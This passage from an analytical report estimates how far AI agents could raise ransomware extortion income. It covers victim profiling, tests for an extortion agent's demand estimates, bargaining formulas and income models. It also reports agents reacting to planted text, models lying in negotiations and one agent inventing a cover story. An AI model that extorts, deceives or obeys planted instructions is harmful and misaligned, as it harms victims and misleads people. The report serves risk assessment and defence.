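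An agent reading stolen files would have had only part of Martino's information. He told the attackers to look for insurance papers among the files they had taken, and an agent might have found those unaided. But he also promised to tell them the most his client would pay once he found out, so that figure came from discussions after the theft. He also knew what the insurer was prepared to approve, which can be less than the policy limit. And the company had no loyal negotiator. The case is therefore closer to an upper limit on what better profiling could earn than to a forecast.

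The criminals' payments to Martino suggest a lower figure. Investigators seized about $10 million in assets from him, or 13 per cent of the $75.3 million. If his help cost them roughly that much, they needed ransoms about 15 per cent higher to break even. This is a crude estimate, because his exact share is not public, the cryptocurrency has changed in value and some of the money came from the attack he carried out with his partners. The Dutch payment data can't refine it, because they don't show which attackers knew a victim was insured.

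### How an agent's estimate can fail

Real cases don't reveal the most a victim would have paid, so they can't show whether an agent priced a demand correctly. A payment shows only that the victim's limit was at least that high, while a victim who refuses may have had a limit just below the last demand or may never have been willing to pay anything. Testers therefore need to invent companies and set the limits themselves. For example, they could give Harrow Freight, an invented haulage company, a limit of $60,000 and build a folder of company files consistent with it. They could then change one fact at a time and check whether the agent's estimate changes as it should.

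One likely error is relying on out-of-date accounts. The folder might contain healthy accounts from two years ago and a recent letter in which Harrow's largest customer cancels its contract. The testers run the agent with and without the letter. If it demands about the same sum both times, it has failed to take the most important document into account.

An agent might also mistake revenue for cash. A haulier can turn over $30 million a year and have little in the bank after paying for fuel, wages and trucks. Testers could check for this mistake with two versions of the folder that have the same revenue but very different bank balances. An agent that prices on revenue alone would give the same figure for both. They could test insurance in a similar way, with one version where the policy covers ransom payments and one where it excludes them.

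Planted documents test the agent's judgement. Raz and colleagues suggest that defenders plant files as traps to reveal an intruder. A false bank statement could also mislead an agent about what the company can afford. To test this, the testers add a forged statement that conflicts with the payroll and tax records elsewhere in the folder. The agent has been fooled if it accepts the forged balance without reporting the conflict. This is a realistic weakness, because the agent in the first JADEPUFFER attack reacted to text that someone had planted.

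Models also sometimes invent figures, and an operator who can't check a figure may base a demand on it. Testers can require the agent to cite a source file for every figure, then check that the figure is in the file. They can also run a version of the test with all the financial records removed, where the right answer is that the limit can't be estimated. If the agent confidently names a sum in that version, it fails, even if the sum is close to $60,000.

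False alarms like the 187 harmless images would appear as irrelevant documents in the agent's reasoning. At autonomy level 2, they waste the time of the person who approves the demand, while at level 3 they can directly affect the price.

The final score should be the money the demands would have earned, since average error can mislead. In the three-victim example, an agent that always estimates 25 per cent too high has the same average error as one that always estimates 25 per cent too low, but with fixed demands the first earns nothing and the second earns $150,000. Repeating the test on the same companies with bargaining allowed would show how many of the high estimates could still lead to payment.

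## Testing whether an agent could negotiate to a payment

Language models can already haggle over a price about as well as trained business students. Getting an extortion victim to pay takes more than haggling. Most victims who bring in professional negotiators pay nothing, and many of their reasons for refusing don't depend on what is said in the negotiation.

To bargain well, an extortionist needs patience and a credible threat and promise. Waiting must be easier for him than for the victim, who must believe that refusing will bring the threatened harm and that paying will prevent it. Waiting puts almost no burden on an agent, since it can keep many conversations open at once. The credibility of the threat and the promise depends on what the agent's operator is able and willing to do, and on what victims have heard about him.

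### What bargaining theory predicts

Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, reduce the talks to a game with three moves. The extortionist makes a demand, the victim makes one counter-offer, and the extortionist either accepts it or breaks off for good. He sometimes turns down money because future victims would offer less if he accepted anything. The game has five main variables:

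- x is what the encrypted data are worth to the victim.
- β is the probability that the key will work.
- R is the demand.
- C is the counter-offer.
- a is the extortionist's aggression, meaning how readily he breaks off over a low offer.

He accepts with probability (C/R)ᵃ, so a lower offer saves the victim money but carries a greater risk of losing the data. The victim's best counter-offer is

C = aβx / (1 + a),

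unless the demand is already lower than this, in which case the victim should simply pay it.

Suppose Harrow Freight's data are worth $75,000 and the key has an 80 per cent chance of working, so Harrow's reservation price is $60,000. If a is 4, Harrow's best counter-offer is $48,000. An extortionist who demands $48,000 gets it, but one who demands $60,000 receives the same counter-offer and rejects it 59 per cent of the time, which cuts his average income to less than $20,000. An agent would therefore do badly by demanding Harrow's reservation price, even if it knew that price exactly.

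Ryan and colleagues also use assumed costs to calculate the most profitable strategy. Profit is highest when a is 4.68, at about 30 per cent of the data's value. Doubling or halving a reduces the profit to about 28 per cent. The extortionist spends about 10 per cent of the data's value on estimating that value, so an agent that did this equally well at no cost would raise the profit to about 41 per cent. The size of that gain depends on the assumed costs, which nobody has measured in real attacks.

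In the bargaining model of Zhang and colleagues, the two sides can go on trading offers, but delay hurts both, because the victim's losses mount and the most it would pay for the key shrinks. If the victim loses money at a rate ℓ(t) and each round lasts a time T, then after n rounds the key is worth

v(n) = ∫ ℓ(t) dt, taken from t = nT onwards,

which is the loss it can still prevent.

Suppose a working key would save Harrow $60,000 today and $6,000 less after each round, and the extortionist won't settle for less than $4,000. The ninth round is the last in which a deal is possible, and the extortionist can demand the remaining $6,000. In the eighth round, Harrow can offer the same $6,000. In the seventh, the extortionist can demand $12,000, because Harrow would pay an extra $6,000 to avoid another round of losses. Repeating this reasoning back to the first round gives an opening demand of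 $30,000, half of the total loss, which Harrow should pay at once.

This result requires each side to know the other's limit. If Harrow had backups and could restore its systems in half the time, the key would save only half as much, and the predicted settlement would fall to about $16,000. In data-only extortion, the loss may not grow with time. For a fixed loss, Zhang and colleagues put the settlement midway between the victim's limit and the least the extortionist would accept, which here is $32,000.

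Ryan and colleagues' formula also gives $30,000 if a is 1. At a = 4 it gives $18,000 more, entirely because Harrow believes the extortionist will break off over a low offer. In their game the victim knows a because its professional negotiator has dealt with the same group before. An operator can tell his agent to be stubborn, but victims can't see that instruction, and they have no past cases by which to judge a new agent.

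### How well models bargain

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 bargained with students who were finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In 68 sessions of a property sale where price was the only issue, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3 per cent of the gain, which is the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. In 40 sessions of a job negotiation with several issues, for which the students received extra coaching, it averaged 46.2 per cent, and the students' small lead could be due to chance.

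The property result may overstate how well GPT-5 would negotiate a ransom. GPT-5 was always the buyer, while an extortionist is in the position of a seller. Zhu and colleagues report no sessions of the same sale between two people, so part of GPT-5's lead may have come from a scenario that favours buyers. But the students were serious opponents, as Zhu and colleagues cite research in which students at this level performed about as well as professional negotiators.

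*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which agents negotiated with each other. Its 253 participants, from more than 50 countries, wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Those with friendly, sympathetic instructions reached agreement more often but got less out of each deal, while assertive ones got more.

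MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports on the published version of the study, which covers more than 180,000 negotiations. One participant told their agent that only winning mattered, and other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to make money. An extortionist faces the same risk. If tougher negotiating raised the average ransom by 10 per cent but lost 20 per cent of the payers, the extortionist's income would fall by 12 per cent.

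The choice of model may matter more than such instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees, and no person approved the deals, so the agents were at level 3. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices or sales. But Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Haiku 4.5. The median price in the market was $12. People represented by Haiku rated their deals as equally fair, so they apparently didn't notice the difference.

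*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also found large differences between models. Leading models reached a deal in 86 to 98 per cent of cases, but their share of the gain varied by up to 50 percentage points. Aggressive strategies sometimes led the opposing model to accept a deal that was worse for it than no deal, which is a risk for any victim that lets a model negotiate on its behalf.

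An agent that has profiled its victim must still use what it knows to get a better price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. They told one side, both sides or neither side what the other cared about most. The models (Qwen3-235B, with DeepSeek-R1 as a check) understood this information but did not reliably use it to get better deals. In the main experiment, telling only the seller the buyer's priorities improved the buyer's result and worsened the seller's. The final agreement depended much more on the first price proposed than on what each side valued.

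Despite this result, an extortion agent might still make good use of what it found in stolen files. Cosentino and colleagues gave their models a ranking of priorities, whereas an insurance policy contains a sum of money, which is what ransom talks are mostly about. They also cite earlier work in which models did exploit private information when price was the only issue. Their result on first prices is more worrying for an operator, because an agent that opened too low would probably also settle too low.

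Skill with words may matter less in negotiation than expected. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested three models twice, once with the other side's offers and written messages and once with the offers alone. The models' ranking did not change, and the two stronger ones, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, got slightly better prices without the messages. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading language models earned similar totals in trading games. Purpose-built statistical programs earned more than either, by making aggressive proposals that others often rejected. If much of the gain comes from calculating offers, a criminal could get it from ordinary software, and a language model would add less.

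### From classroom bargaining to a ransom

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had participants divide 100 points with another person or with a GPT-based agent. The points lost value after every rejected offer. Participants offered less to the AI than to a human, and they accepted unfair offers from the AI more readily when its earnings might go to another participant. A ransom also goes to a person, but the victim has reason to resent that person and would probably not show the same goodwill.

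*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes the wider evidence on how people respond to AI negotiators as mixed. It also cites an experiment on negotiation between people in which anger won concessions only from those with poor alternatives. If the same is true of extortion, a tested backup makes a victim less likely to give in to angry pressure, as well as making the decryption key less valuable to them.

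The experiments also differ from extortion in what was at stake and in how often the talks succeeded.

| Setting | AI model | Other side | At stake | Talks ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Other agents | Prizes such as recognition and free training | 81% for the agent with the best overall results |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Business students | Course credit and a lottery | 92% and 93% |
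| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Other agents | Goods with a median price of $12 | 186 deals from over 500 listed items |
| Fu and colleagues | A GPT model | Laboratory participants | At most 4,000 yen, plus a fixed fee | Not given |
| Coveware's cases, third quarter of 2026 | None reported | Organisations under attack | A median payment of $400,000 | Just over 20% |

The high deal rates in the classroom are weak evidence of how often victims would pay, because Zhu and colleagues designed their main scenarios so that both sides could gain from a deal. Many extortion victims can restore their files or refuse on principle, so they have nothing to gain at any price. An agent that reached a deal in 95 per cent of classroom negotiations might still be paid by only one victim in five.

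Fear could make a victim more or less likely to pay. A frightened manager might pay quickly, or might hand the matter to a lawyer and stop replying. These experiments can't show which is more common, because nobody in them had reason to be afraid.

If the victim hires a professional, the agent has to deal with a skilled negotiator. Dinsmore's *Cyber Threat Actor Group, Nitrogen, Unveils New Countermeasure in Ransom Negotiations*, a note from a US law firm, explains that such negotiators can lower the ransom, extend deadlines and stall until the victim has restored its systems. The decision to pay usually rests with directors, who take advice from lawyers, and with an insurer if there is one. An agent that persuades the negotiator therefore still has to convince people who may never read its messages, although insurance may raise the amount the company can pay.

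A stalling victim is especially hard for an agent to recognise because he behaves much like one who intends to pay, answering messages, asking for proof and making small offers. An agent that treated each reply as progress would give him the time he needs. In Zhang and colleagues' model, each round of delay lowers the most a victim would pay. A victim who is quietly restoring files also needs the key less each day, which fits the finding from the Dutch cases that talks lasting more days were less likely to end in payment.

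Some human gangs have already reacted to professional negotiators. Dinsmore reports that the ransomware group Nitrogen blocks internet addresses it connects with earlier failed negotiations. An agent could apply such a rule without any bargaining skill. It would be harder to judge whether a slow company is waiting for its directors to meet or is nearly back in operation. None of the experiments in the table tested this.

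### Whether victims would pay an unknown agent

A victim who pays first has to trust the extortionist to supply the key. Zhang and colleagues show that this trust is fragile because, once paid, the extortionist needs some effort to supply the key but almost none to delete it. If he has no reputation to protect, he gains nothing by supplying it. A rational victim expects this and refuses to pay, and the extortionist destroys the data to make his next threat more convincing. In the paper's model, the victim pays only if the price is acceptable and the extortionist's future income from being trusted exceeds the cost of supplying the key.

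A threat to publish stolen files is easier to believe than a promise about what the agent will do once paid. Publishing takes little effort, and even an operator who never restores anything can do it. But a victim convinced that an agent will publish may be equally convinced that it will publish even after payment.

Real victims are less strict than the theory suggests. Some have paid FulcrumSec, which began operating only in about September 2025, so a long record isn't essential. Victims can also ask an extortionist to decrypt a few files as a test, as many did in the LockBit chats. A successful test shows that he has a working key, but not that he will hand it over or that it will recover everything. The first JADEPUFFER agent could not have passed such a test because it lost its key.

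Many such agents could reduce what victims pay any extortionist. Suppose established groups' keys work 80 per cent of the time, and half of all demands now come from agents whose keys never work. If Harrow can't tell which kind it is facing, it expects a 40 per cent chance of recovery. With the same data and the same a as before, its best counter-offer falls from $48,000 to $24,000. The established groups would lose half their income from victims like Harrow.

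How far this would happen depends on whether victims can tell extortionists apart. Ryan and colleagues assume that professional negotiators can, because they learn from experience how reliable each type of ransomware is. Victims who hire them would keep paying groups that deliver but would refuse to pay unknown agents. Companies without such advice are more likely to confuse the two, so trust would probably fall most among small victims, which are also the ones that cheap agents make worth pursuing.

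An established service could also let agents use its name, as LockBit already did with human beginners. Ryan and colleagues treat reliable encryption as a development cost that an extortionist can spread over many victims, so a service with a proven tool could support more agents cheaply. If the service also held the keys and handled delivery, victims would need to trust only the service. This is a strong reply to the argument that agents can't build a reputation, because the necessary division of labour already exists.

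A ransomware service that lends its name to agents takes a risk. A single affiliate left LockBit's Chinese victim with locked files after the victim had paid, and agents could repeat such failures many times before anyone at the service noticed. A name is also easy to copy. Cerutti and colleagues describe an unstable market in which ransomware brands replace, absorb or imitate one another, and some newer groups started from leaked code. Victims would therefore want evidence that an agent worked for the service, such as being able to reach it through the service's own negotiation site.

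Using an established gang's name would help an agent least in data-only extortion, since even LockBit kept data it had been paid to delete. This is also where cheap agents are most likely to make victims less willing to pay. That would reduce criminals' income, but it would not protect the people whose records are in the stolen files, since an agent can publish them whether or not anyone pays.

### Failures over days of talk

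Real ransom talks can run to more than 100 messages over several weeks, but Zhu and colleagues allowed at most six rounds. *The Imitation Game* (2025) used chatbots posing as customers in live conversations with people involved in online crime. Only 15 per cent of the conversations ended prematurely, and many included bargaining over prices, but the median length was three rounds. Models can evidently pass as people in such conversations, but these studies don't show whether they can keep a story consistent for two weeks.

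Vaccaro and Curhan argue that agents can keep up a chosen manner without tiring, even with a hostile counterpart. But an agent can keep its tone and still make false or inconsistent claims. In *Project Deal*, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online. The invention was harmless there, but if an extortion agent said on Monday that it had copied Harrow's payroll and on Thursday that it had copied only contracts, Harrow's lawyer would have a reason to doubt everything else it said.

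Models also lie deliberately, or at least say things that contradict what they know. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to identify such statements and checked its judgements against human annotations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50 per cent when price was the only issue and 23 per cent when there were several. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take slightly more of the gain, while those with better reputations took slightly less. Six rounds leave little time for a lie to be discovered, so the advantage from lying might shrink or reverse in longer talks with a professional who keeps notes.

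Suppose an agent invents a deadline, telling Harrow that Friday is final when its operator has prepared nothing for that day. When Friday passes without consequence, Harrow learns that the agent's threats may be empty. In the game of Ryan and colleagues, this means a lower *a*, and a fall from 4 to 1 would cut Harrow's best counter-offer from $48,000 to $30,000. Human gangs such as Conti bluff too, but a human negotiator usually knows he is bluffing and can prepare to be tested.

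Models made needless concessions in several of the experiments. The sellers in the car sale studied by Cosentino and colleagues were more accommodating than the buyers. When models had to name something they wanted in return for each concession, their single offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Four of the models tested by Zhu and colleagues accepted a deal worse than walking away in 2 to 5 per cent of cases. An extortionist would lose little from this last error, because almost any payment is better for him than none, but he would lose more by giving large discounts too early.

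Some weaknesses have disappeared quickly. In the same tests, GPT-4.1 did its calculations correctly in only 5 per cent of cases, while GPT-5 did so in 99.6 per cent. A failure recorded in 2025 may therefore no longer protect anyone, particularly if it involves arithmetic or following a required format. Failures to judge another person's honesty may last longer, since better reasoning can't supply facts that the victim is hiding.

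Agents can also fall for instructions or false facts that the victim's side supplies. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, the agent that claimed the most value did so partly by tricking other agents into revealing the worst terms they would accept. The agent with the best overall results had instructions that guarded against this. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may resist such tricks better, but the first JADEPUFFER agent reacted to planted text in 2026. An extortion agent that revealed the lowest sum its operator would accept would lose most of its bargaining power.

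False claims are harder to guard against because they don't have to look like instructions. Harrow's lawyer might say that the insurer has refused cover, and the agent might have no document that settles the question. A human extortionist faces the same uncertainty. Prices improved slightly when *TERMS-Bench* removed the other side's messages, which suggests that those messages sometimes persuade even strong models to accept a worse deal. At level 2 an operator could catch such a mistake before it reached the victim, but he would have to read the conversation himself, so the agent would save him less work.

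## Estimating how much agents would add

An agent that helped criminals break into more organisations would probably add more to their income than one that only bargained better. The size of the gain is very uncertain, since the high end of one published estimate for a single kind of attack is 200 times the low end. Working through the arithmetic still helps identify which assumptions most affect the result.

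### The income equation

An extortionist's expected net income over a year is

income = N × b × t × p × S − C.

Here N is the number of organisations the attacker targets and b is the share he breaches. A share t of the breached organisations open talks, and a share p of those pay. S is the mean settlement, and C is the total cost of the operation, including any commission to a ransomware service.

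Suppose an extortionist breaches 100 organisations, 60 per cent of them talk, 25 per cent of those pay, and the mean settlement is $100,000. He collects 15 payments, or $1.5 million before costs. An agent that raised the mean settlement by 10 per cent would add $150,000. An agent that doubled the number of breached organisations would add $1.5 million if the new victims resembled the old ones. If the new victims were smaller and settled for $20,000 on average, they would add $300,000, assuming they talked and paid at the same rates.

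Gains multiply because each one also applies to the income the others add. Doubling the breaches and raising settlements by 10 per cent gives $3.3 million, which is $150,000 more than if the two gains were added together. Small improvements at many stages can therefore matter. A 10 per cent rise in each of the five factors would increase income before costs by 61 per cent.

The overall success rate can't be higher than the smallest share. If an extortionist breaches 6 per cent of the organisations he attacks, even a perfect negotiator earns nothing from the other 94 per cent. If any factor is zero, the result is zero, as could have happened in the first JADEPUFFER attack because of the lost key.

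Automating one task can save a gang no more than that task's share of its costs. If correspondence makes up 5 per cent of costs, an agent that handles it for nothing saves 5 per cent. The LockBit logs show that one person could have handled the whole service's messages, so this saving is probably small. An agent is worth much more if it allows the gang to take on victims it would otherwise have ignored.

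### When a case costs almost nothing

A case breaks even when the settlement equals the cost of handling the case divided by the chance that the victim pays. If that chance is 10 per cent, a case that costs $2,000 to handle needs a settlement of $20,000 to break even. If an agent handles it for $20, it needs a settlement of only $200.

Raz and colleagues argue on these grounds that automation makes small victims worth extorting. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues more generally that attackers want the highest total profit across many different victims, so even a low success rate can be profitable.

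How far this holds depends on which costs the calculation includes. The $20 covers the agent's work but not access to the victim's network. If a broker charges $500 for access, the break-even settlement is $5,200 with an agent and $25,000 with a person. Using an agent therefore lowers the break-even settlement by only 79 per cent, even though it lowers the handling cost by 99 per cent.

The chance of payment matters just as much. If only one victim in a thousand pays, the $20 case requires a $20,000 settlement, the same as the $2,000 case when one in ten pays. A drop this large is possible, since Cl0p's payment rate fell from about 25 per cent to almost nothing in four years.

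A profitable case may also add very little. If 10 per cent of a thousand extra victims paid $1,000 each, they would bring in $100,000, and handling all thousand would cost $20,000. The $80,000 profit is less than one average settlement in the first example.

### What holds income back

The number of compromised networks limits how many victims an agent can extort. An agent that is good at breaking into networks can increase that number, but one that only negotiates cannot.

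Poor delivery and falling trust reduce the share of victims who pay. If doubling the number of breached organisations halved that share, from 25 to 12.5 per cent of those who talk, the extortionist would still collect $1.5 million.

Losses in collecting payments further reduce what an agent adds. An extortionist who loses 10 per cent of his payments to seizures or dishonest partners also loses 10 per cent of any extra money the agent brought in. The agent does little to prevent these losses, because the extortionist still has to turn the cryptocurrency into money he can spend.

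More victims also attract more police attention. LockBit's income fell by almost 80 per cent in 2024, the year of the police operation against it. If taking on more victims raised the yearly chance of such an operation by 20 percentage points, expected income would fall by 16 per cent, more than cancelling a 10 per cent improvement in settlements. Small victims may each attract less attention, which Murray and colleagues give as one reason criminals choose them.

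### How published models get their numbers

A team led by Malcolm Murray of the research organisation SaferAI multiplies factors in much the same way. One of their nine models covers gangs of about ten people who use double extortion against companies with 75 to 250 employees. It estimates yearly harm by multiplying the number of gangs, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack.

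Some of these inputs are little more than educated guesses. For example, the researchers used a figure of 200 attempts per gang per year. Estimates based on staff time and past attacks gave 150 and 350 respectively, and they calculated that a gang would need 400 to receive about one ransom a month.

They estimate the chance of a successful breach at 6.4 per cent by multiplying the probabilities of nine steps. To estimate how AI might change each probability, they had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. With AI as it was in October 2025, no step's most likely value rose by more than about 11 percentage points, and one fell slightly. Multiplying the new values gives about 11 per cent, a rise of roughly 70 per cent, because modest gains compound across the steps. The comparison is rough, since a product of most likely values is not itself the most likely value.

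The table gives the most likely values, with 5th to 95th percentile ranges in brackets. "Full benchmark score" refers to an AI that can solve every task in the two hacking benchmarks the researchers used.

| Input or result | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | Full benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
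| Breached victims who pay | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) | 30% (12–62%) |
| Total yearly harm | $102 million | $103 million ($8.8 million–$1.75 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The first two totals look almost equal because the $102 million comes from multiplying the inputs together, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided simulated distribution. The average harm in this model did rise with AI.

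The payment rate hardly changes, but this is weak evidence that AI cannot bargain. The simulated experts had to judge the extortion step from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their benchmarks suits ransom negotiation, and chose Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of the quality of the encryption. The simulated experts therefore had no information about how well the AI could read accounts or negotiate.

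Nine human experts, out of 43 invited, also gave estimates for this model. For every input, each expert gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and said how confident they were. They then discussed the results with each other and answered again. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI value he was supposed to start from, and another gave the same answer for one input at every level of AI ability. The human panel expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated panel did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

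The estimated effect of AI on ransom size depends on how the ransom question in this model is read. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of simulated expert panels, points out that the starting point could be either $550,000, the mean among victims who pay, or about $165,000, the mean across all successful attacks if 30 per cent of victims pay. Murray and colleagues' most likely ransom with AI, about $627,000, is 14 per cent above the first figure and nearly four times the second. When *Scalable Delphi* clarified the wording, every estimate for the weakest AI came within 6 per cent of $550,000, so the smaller increase is more plausible.

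A reader commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong about this kind of modelling, suspects that experts would do better if asked directly about the yearly damage. The objection has some merit, because errors multiply as uplift does. If experts overestimate each of nine steps by 10 per cent, the product is more than twice what it should be. But a direct guess doesn't show whether the expected damage comes from break-ins or from bargaining, which an assessor needs to know to choose a countermeasure. Asking for both the direct guess and the step-by-step estimates, and investigating any large gap, would be better than relying on either alone.

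Google DeepMind's approach estimates the cost of attacks but not the income from them. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, asked ten security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 historical attacks without AI. Each expert estimated the person-days and expenses for every phase of two attacks, as intervals. A second expert reviewed or commented on the estimates. The researchers converted the time into money at $500,000 a year and called any phase that took at least 10 per cent of the total a bottleneck.

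Preparing the tools took 36 per cent of an attack's cost on average, and researching the target took 19 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is a "cost collapse", in which AI makes the stages that have been too expensive for most criminals cheap. Their percentages suggest that if AI made preparing the tools free and nothing else changed, the same budget would pay for only about 1.6 times as many attacks.

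These costs are a poor guide to the costs of extortion. The researchers chose attacks that did, or could have done, exceptional damage, including several by governments, and did not treat negotiation as a separate phase. A single case can also distort the averages. The final phase, in which attackers do what they came for, cost $525,000 on average with the SolarWinds espionage campaign included and $16,500 without it. Google's experts are priced at $500,000 a year, but Murray and colleagues assume $30,000 for a Russian professional. At that rate, any saving in labour would be about 17 times smaller.

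Models of other kinds of AI-enabled attack give equally wide ranges. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* puts the additional yearly harm from one type of access to AI at $7.9 billion, $39.3 billion or $78.7 billion, depending on the baseline assumed. Its central estimate of total harm rises only from $49.9 billion for a model that fails all ten runs of a simulated network attack to $55.9 billion for one that succeeds in two. In a small expert survey for GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, median expected damages rose two- to fivefold, assuming AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite tools.

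Older estimates were lower. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concluded that the models of early 2025 might raise a criminal group's chance of successfully developing and deploying malware by 5 to 10 per cent. Models have since improved so much that this figure is only of historical interest.

### Putting in figures from real cases

The illustrative example is close to what happened at LockBit. Forescout found that 67 per cent of victims had a meaningful conversation and 14 per cent of all victims paid, compared with 60 and 15 per cent in the example. But the share who talked could be as low as 16 per cent if affiliates attacked all of the roughly 550 targets they had prepared ransomware for.

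Most other sources give payers as a share of all victims, so the next table combines the two shares. It changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their illustrative values.

| Input | Illustrative value | Low and high figures | Resulting income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations breached in a year | 100 | 13 (one gang in Murray and colleagues' model) to 2,000 (Cl0p's MOVEit campaign) | $195,000 to $30 million |
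| Share of them that pay | 15% | 2.5% (MOVEit) to 48% (Sophos survey) | $250,000 to $4.8 million |
| Mean settlement | $100,000 | $21,000 (LockBit) to $1.9 million (Coveware, second quarter of 2026) | $315,000 to $28 million |

The result depends most on the number of breached organisations, then on the mean settlement. The high figures cannot all apply to one criminal, because together they would produce $1.8 billion a year, more than twice the $820 million that Chainalysis traced for all ransomware in 2025. The method that let Cl0p reach so many victims also gave it one of the lowest payment rates on record.

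The table shows how much criminals differ from one another, which is a poor guide to how much an agent could change any one of them. For that, the simulated experts' estimates are a starting point. Applied to the $1.5 million example, their figures imply these gains:

- about $1.1 million from a higher chance of breaching each target
- about $200,000 from a higher payment rate
- about $210,000 from larger settlements.

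Together the three gains would more than double income. But if agents damaged trust so badly that the payment rate halved, income would stay almost exactly the same despite better access and larger settlements. An assessor should therefore look first at access, then at whether victims keep paying, and then at bargaining skill.

Insurance claims so far also suggest that AI mainly helps attackers gain access. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), which covers the cyber insurer's claims for the first half of the year, reports that the autonomous attacks in the headlines did not reach its clients and that AI's main effect was to make phishing and other deception more successful. However, one insurer's clients are not a representative sample of all victims, and novices may attack uninsured organisations.

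### Gangs, novices and the extortion of individuals

Agents could plausibly add between 10 and 100 per cent to an established gang's income. The gang in Murray and colleagues' model makes 200 attempts a year, breaches about 13 companies and receives about four payments, worth $2.1 million in total. Raising settlements by 10 per cent would add $210,000. Replacing all ten members with agents would save only $300,000 in wages. Raising the breach rate to 11 per cent and settlements by 15 per cent would roughly double income, to about $4.2 million.

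The number of attempts could rise well beyond the 215 that the simulated experts estimated, since they expected police attention and a lack of infrastructure to keep it down. In the SaferAI model, staff time limits a whole gang to about three attempts a week. But Anthropic reports that GTG-50020, acting with AI agents, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. GTG-50020 reused one method and sought AI access keys, not ransoms, so this doesn't show that anyone could extort thirty companies that quickly, but it does suggest that the time needed per attempt has fallen sharply.

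Bargaining matters more to gangs that pursue the largest victims, because those victims are few and each payment is big. About 19 of Coveware's clients paid about $36 million in total in the second quarter of 2026. Raising those payments by 10 per cent would have added $3.6 million, about as much as two more average payments. In Murray and colleagues' model of attacks on large companies, harm falls slightly with AI, but they attribute part of the fall to the simulated experts' unusually narrow ranges, so the model is not good evidence that such gangs have nothing to gain.

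A lone novice earns almost nothing without an agent and would probably gain little money by using one. Of the 18 smaller ransoms at LockBit, nine went to a single affiliate whom the service had marked as verified. At most ten of the other 72 affiliates received a payment. Excluding the disputed $2 million ransom, the 72 affiliates' victims paid about $100,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 per affiliate over more than four months. That is before subtracting LockBit's commission and the $777 joining fee that some affiliates paid.

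An agent that could break into networks would remove the novice's main obstacle. If he breached ten victims a year and earned LockBit's average of $2,900 from each, he would make $29,000, about the yearly wage that Murray and colleagues assume for a Russian professional. If victims trusted him half as much as they trusted LockBit, he might earn half of that. If his agent lost the decryption keys, he would soon earn nothing. The total that agents would add depends mainly on how many novices try and how many give up, and there is no good estimate of either.

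Cheap conversation could make the largest proportional difference in mass extortion of individuals. Suppose one in a hundred people contacted pays $500. Each contact then brings in $5 on average, which would not cover $10 of human labour but would cover 50 cents of an agent's time. Agents would make the operation profitable even if they were no more persuasive than people.

No known case yet shows agents doing this. Besides conversation, an extortionist needs material that people fear losing control of, and large numbers of small payments give banks and platforms many chances to notice him. Agents could greatly increase the number of victims, but the income would probably be modest. Confidence in both judgements is low.

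### Harm that income leaves out

A victim who refuses to pay may still suffer most of the damage. Murray and colleagues estimate that recovering from a successful attack costs a smaller company $650,000, including downtime, staff time, equipment and lost business, while the expected ransom is $165,000. Recovery therefore makes up about 80 per cent of the harm in their model.

Applied to the 100 breached organisations in the first example, that figure gives $65 million in recovery costs alongside $1.5 million in ransoms. Doubling the number of breaches would add another $65 million in recovery costs, while a 10 per cent better settlement would add none. Access therefore matters even more for harm than for income. An estimate that counts only ransom income would rank the two kinds of agent correctly but badly understate the difference in the harm they cause.

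The recovery figure comes from a survey of companies, whose answers could be too high or too low. Rodriguez and colleagues note that companies may overstate their losses, because some of the revenue moves elsewhere instead of disappearing. However, effects on suppliers and customers are easy to miss. The smallest victims would also spend much less than $650,000.

Even so, the gap is wide enough to matter for novices. A thousand novices, each breaching ten organisations a year, would collect $29 million at LockBit's rates, less than 4 per cent of the ransomware payments traced in 2025. If recovery cost each victim only a tenth of the SaferAI figure, the total damage would be $650 million. Incompetent operators could cause that much damage without earning anything, because an agent that destroys data and loses the key does more damage than one that returns the files.

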